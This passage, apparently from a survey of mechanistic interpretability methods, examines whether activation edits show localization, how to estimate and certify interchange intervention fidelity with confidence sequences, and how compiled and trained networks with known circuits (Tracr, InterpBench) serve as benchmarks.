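Wang and Veitch (2025) give a starker example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They started from an earlier finding that adding a vector to 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B made its answers more truthful. Those were the heads whose activations best allowed probes to separate true answers from false ones. The same kind of edit at 16 random heads worked much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

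But the vectors came from the same activations as the choice of heads, so they may have been poorly suited to other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used questions with known true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edit did about as well at the 16 chosen heads as fine-tuning across all the heads, and it was often just as good at 16 random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full fine-tuning, though none of these had scored well with the probes.

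The other 19 heads did not match it, so location matters to some degree. But the experiment measures whether a trained signal inserted at a head can steer the rest of the model, which is possible from many places. It doesn't measure what the head contributes when nobody edits it. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring a model's truthfulness by reading a few heads requires those heads to be necessary for truthfulness, and a successful edit can't establish that they are.

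## Sampling, controls and networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody can try every edit on every input of a language model, so researchers test a sample and report an average. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such average, and its value depends on which inputs and edits they sample.

Suppose a researcher tests whether the two-input network computes AND, again counting any value above 0.5 as 1. Some edits write a = 1 and others write a = 2, and both count as setting A to 1. As before, only the edits that write 2 can fail, and they fail whenever b is 0. If all four inputs are equally common, b is 0 half the time, so the network and AND agree in 95% of tests when a tenth of the edits write 2, and in 75% when half do. If a tenth write 2 but every input has b = 0, they agree in 90%. All three figures are correct, but each measures agreement over a different mix of edits and inputs.

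Asiaee therefore treats fidelity, the rate of agreement, as an estimand with two stated distributions:

F = 1 − E[Z], with inputs drawn from D and interventions drawn from Π,

where Z is 1 if the network and its explanation disagree and 0 if they agree.

In one experiment, Asiaee used a small network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits. The explanations were reduced versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test replaced the values of some retained units with their values from another image, in both the network and the reduced version, and checked whether the two still gave the same digit. The test swapped each retained unit with probability p. With 256 retained units, p = 0.1 swaps about 26 of them, while p = 0.5 swaps about 128, so the retained units mix the two images about equally. The best reduced version of this size had a fidelity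 of 0.990 at p = 0.1 and 0.689 at p = 0.5.

The choice of p also affected comparisons between methods. With 128 units, merging units scored 0.956 at p = 0.1, and keeping the most variable units scored 0.917. At p = 0.5, they scored 0.483 and 0.493, too close to tell which method was better.

### How many tests are enough

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, adds a margin of error to such scores. Suppose the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and every score lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average misses the true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error the researcher accepts, gives

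n = log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of error of ±0.05 at 95% confidence requires log(40)/0.005, or about 738 tests. Halving the margin takes four times as many. Scanning all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and reporting the best one gives 144 chances of being wrong. Dividing δ by 144 allows for this and raises the requirement to 1,732 tests per head.

The formula no longer holds if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a good-looking result. With ordinary 95% intervals, ten equally spaced checks raise the chance that at least one interval misses the true value from 5% to about 19%.

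A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It gives an interval after every test, and with probability 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can check the results and stop at any time. The simplest version gives the nth interval an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), and these add up to at most δ however long the experiment lasts. The intervals are wider, so a margin of 0.05 now takes 4,172 tests.

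A version based on betting needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. To rule out a disagreement rate of 10%, the researcher tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that disagreements are rarer than that. If the rate were 10%, the bets would be fair, and the gambler would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the researcher can therefore reject the 10% rate at the 95% confidence level. With the largest bet the method allows, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 agreements in a row are enough. When Asiaee compared the digit network with itself, the method took 64 tests, partly because it places no bet on the first one.

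Asiaee also tested attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of supplying the right name. These tests copied groups of 3 to 13 heads from the source run into the base run and measured how much of the gap in logit difference this recovered. The table shows how many tests each claim needed, with p = 0.1 for the digit network.

| Claim | Estimate | Tests, simple sequence | Tests, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
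| Digits, 256 most variable units: fidelity at least 0.90 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digits, merged into 256 units: fidelity at least 0.90 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Digits, 256 random units: fidelity at least 0.90 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| GPT-2, 3 heads: recovery at least 0.90 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 |
| GPT-2, 13 heads: recovery at least 0.90 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 |
| GPT-2, 13 heads: recovery at least 0.95 | 0.972 | Over 2,000 | 357 |

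Asiaee clipped each recovery score to the range 0 to 1 because the method needs bounded scores. This hides overshooting, because a patch that recovers 140% of the gap gets the same score as one that recovers 100%. An unexpectedly large effect can be a warning sign.

### Searching for failures

A researcher may want to oversample edits that are likely to fail, but this changes the average. In the AND example where a tenth of the edits write a = 2, the true disagreement rate is 5%. If the researcher samples those edits half the time, the raw rate rises to 25%. Asiaee corrects this by multiplying each result by the edit's share in Π divided by its share in the sample. Edits that write 2 get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and edits that write 1 get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Only edits that write 2 produce disagreements, so the corrected rate is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. To keep the weights from becoming too large,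 the sampler draws from Π with probability 1 − α, which limits every weight to 1/(1 − α).

In the digit experiments, searching for failures didn't save tests. Showing that a fidelity of about 0.55 was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with random sampling and 118 with a search that learned from earlier failures. Showing that a fidelity of about 0.92 was at least 0.90 took 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 with the search. The search may still be a good way to collect failures for study, but these figures don't measure that.

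These statistics show how reliable the score is, but not whether the edit is clean. Asiaee says the method estimates a causal quantity but can't establish that the explanation captures the network's causal structure. If an edit succeeds 91% of the time through a hidden pathway, as some did in Liu and Chen's experiments, more tests only narrow the interval around 91%.

Adding tests also can't compensate for states the experiment never reaches. Kadu and colleagues show that an experiment can distinguish two hypotheses exactly when their predictions differ in at least one state it reaches. For example, edits that write only 0 or 1 to a and b cannot reveal whether the two-input network has its second unit.

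### Programs compiled into transformers

To check whether a method gives the right answer, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, a feedforward layer writes 1 to one coordinate of the residual stream if the current token is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages that coordinate over the tokens so far and writes the result to another coordinate. Every variable has its own perpendicular subspace, so a researcher can overwrite one without changing the others at the place of the edit, and a test that reports a side effect there is wrong.

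Compiled models are unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero and their features don't share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but it stored each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate coordinate for each position. The original program therefore no longer exactly described the mechanism.

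Compression may not reproduce superposition either. When *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compressed a Tracr model, its measure never showed more features than dimensions, and with too few dimensions the model failed. The paper attributes this to too many features being active at once in these small programs. Lindner and colleagues, however, had seen some features overlap.

Language models can now write a network's weights without training it. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) calls this weight-space programming. The resulting networks resemble compiled models. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) rebuilt 21 such transformers and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero.

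### Training a network to have a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic networks trained to follow known programs. It has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the names task. An existing method, interchange intervention training, rewards a network when swapping one of its components has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program. Components that match no variable can still influence the output, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped those during training and penalised any change in the output. The resulting weights were distributed much more like those of ordinary trained networks.

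The circuits are "known" only for certain edits. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing components outside the circuit with their means had no effect, but replacing some of them with zero did. They say this may mean that the circuits aren't entirely true, or may reflect the unreliability of zero ablation. A likely reason is that the training penalised only effects that vary between inputs, so a component outside the circuit could still supply a constant that the network needs, which zeroing would remove.

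Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten of these networks to check whether the usual faithfulness score identifies the better of two equally large circuits. The score measures how closely the network's output probabilities match the original's after everything outside the circuit is ablated. They called a circuit better if it gave the original network's answer more often on new prompts. With replacement values from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. With zeros as replacement values, it scored higher in up to 70.2% of pairs. This higher figure partly reflects disagreement between the two kinds of ablation, because they always used values from other prompts to judge which circuit was better.

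Other work extends these test networks in two directions:

- *Larger models.* Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained GPT-2 large to carry a compiled program's variables in its residual stream. It solved 95% of ordinary additions but only 0.9% of those with four-digit numbers. They conclude that the model probably doesn't represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data.
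- *Explanations.* Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled the role of 163 components in 84 InterpBench networks and had language models work out those roles by experiment. The best chose the right category for 79% of components.

### What success on a known network implies

Finding the right mechanism in one of these networks shows that a method can work when the variables exist and the network does little else. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar". An ordinary language model may not have the variable, may store it in directions that overlap with many others, or may use several mechanisms for the same task. Success on a network whose mechanism is known doesn't show that the method works in any of these cases.

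Gupta and colleagues regard failure as more decisive, and argue that a method that can't find these circuits won't give faithful results in the most advanced models. That seems too strong, because failure can come from how the test network was made. Their networks had very small gradients, possibly because of the training, and these small gradients may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly.

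A result from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark also suggests caution about generalising from networks with known circuits. In one such network, built for the names task, patching each connection separately did worse than chance at identifying the circuit's connections (an AUROC of 0.28, against 0.44 for random scores). On the same task in GPT-2, this method found the circuits that best reproduced the model's behaviour. The two tests used different measures, and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, but its poor result on the known network didn't predict a poor one on GPT-2.

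### A record for one edit

In the two-input network, every check can be done by hand. The middle column of the table gives the complete record for setting b to 1 in the run (1,0), when all four inputs are natural. The last column gives the record for setting the sum s = a + b to 2 in the same run by writing (2,0).

| Entry | b = 1 | s = 2, written as (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | b | s = a + b |
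| Realisation | Write 1 to b | Write 2 to a. **Fails:** (1,1) also sets s to 2, but gives a different output |
| Held fixed | The input, a = 1 and both units' equations | The input, b = 0 and both units' equations |
| Off-target change | None | **Fails:** a rises from 1 to 2 and affects y by a route that bypasses s |
| Reachability | The input (1,1) produces the state (1,1) | **Fails:** no input gives a = 2 |
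| Units activated | The first unit, as on the input (1,1) | **Fails:** both units, although the second is 0 in every natural run |
| Effect measured | The total effect of b on y when a is 1: y rises from 0 to 1 | **Fails:** y rises from 0 to 2, but half of this comes through the second unit, so it isn't the effect of s |
| Inputs covered | (1,0) only | (1,0) only |

The record for b = 1 supports a claim about one run, because b affects y only when a is 1. A researcher can run all four inputs here, so a wider claim needs no confidence interval.

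Some of the failures in the last column disappear if the researcher describes the edit as setting a to 2. The realisation is then unambiguous, the change in a is intended, and the full rise in y is an effect of a. The edit still fails on reachability and units activated. Writing (1,1) instead would set s to 2 in a natural state. In the run (1,0), that is the same edit as setting b to 1.
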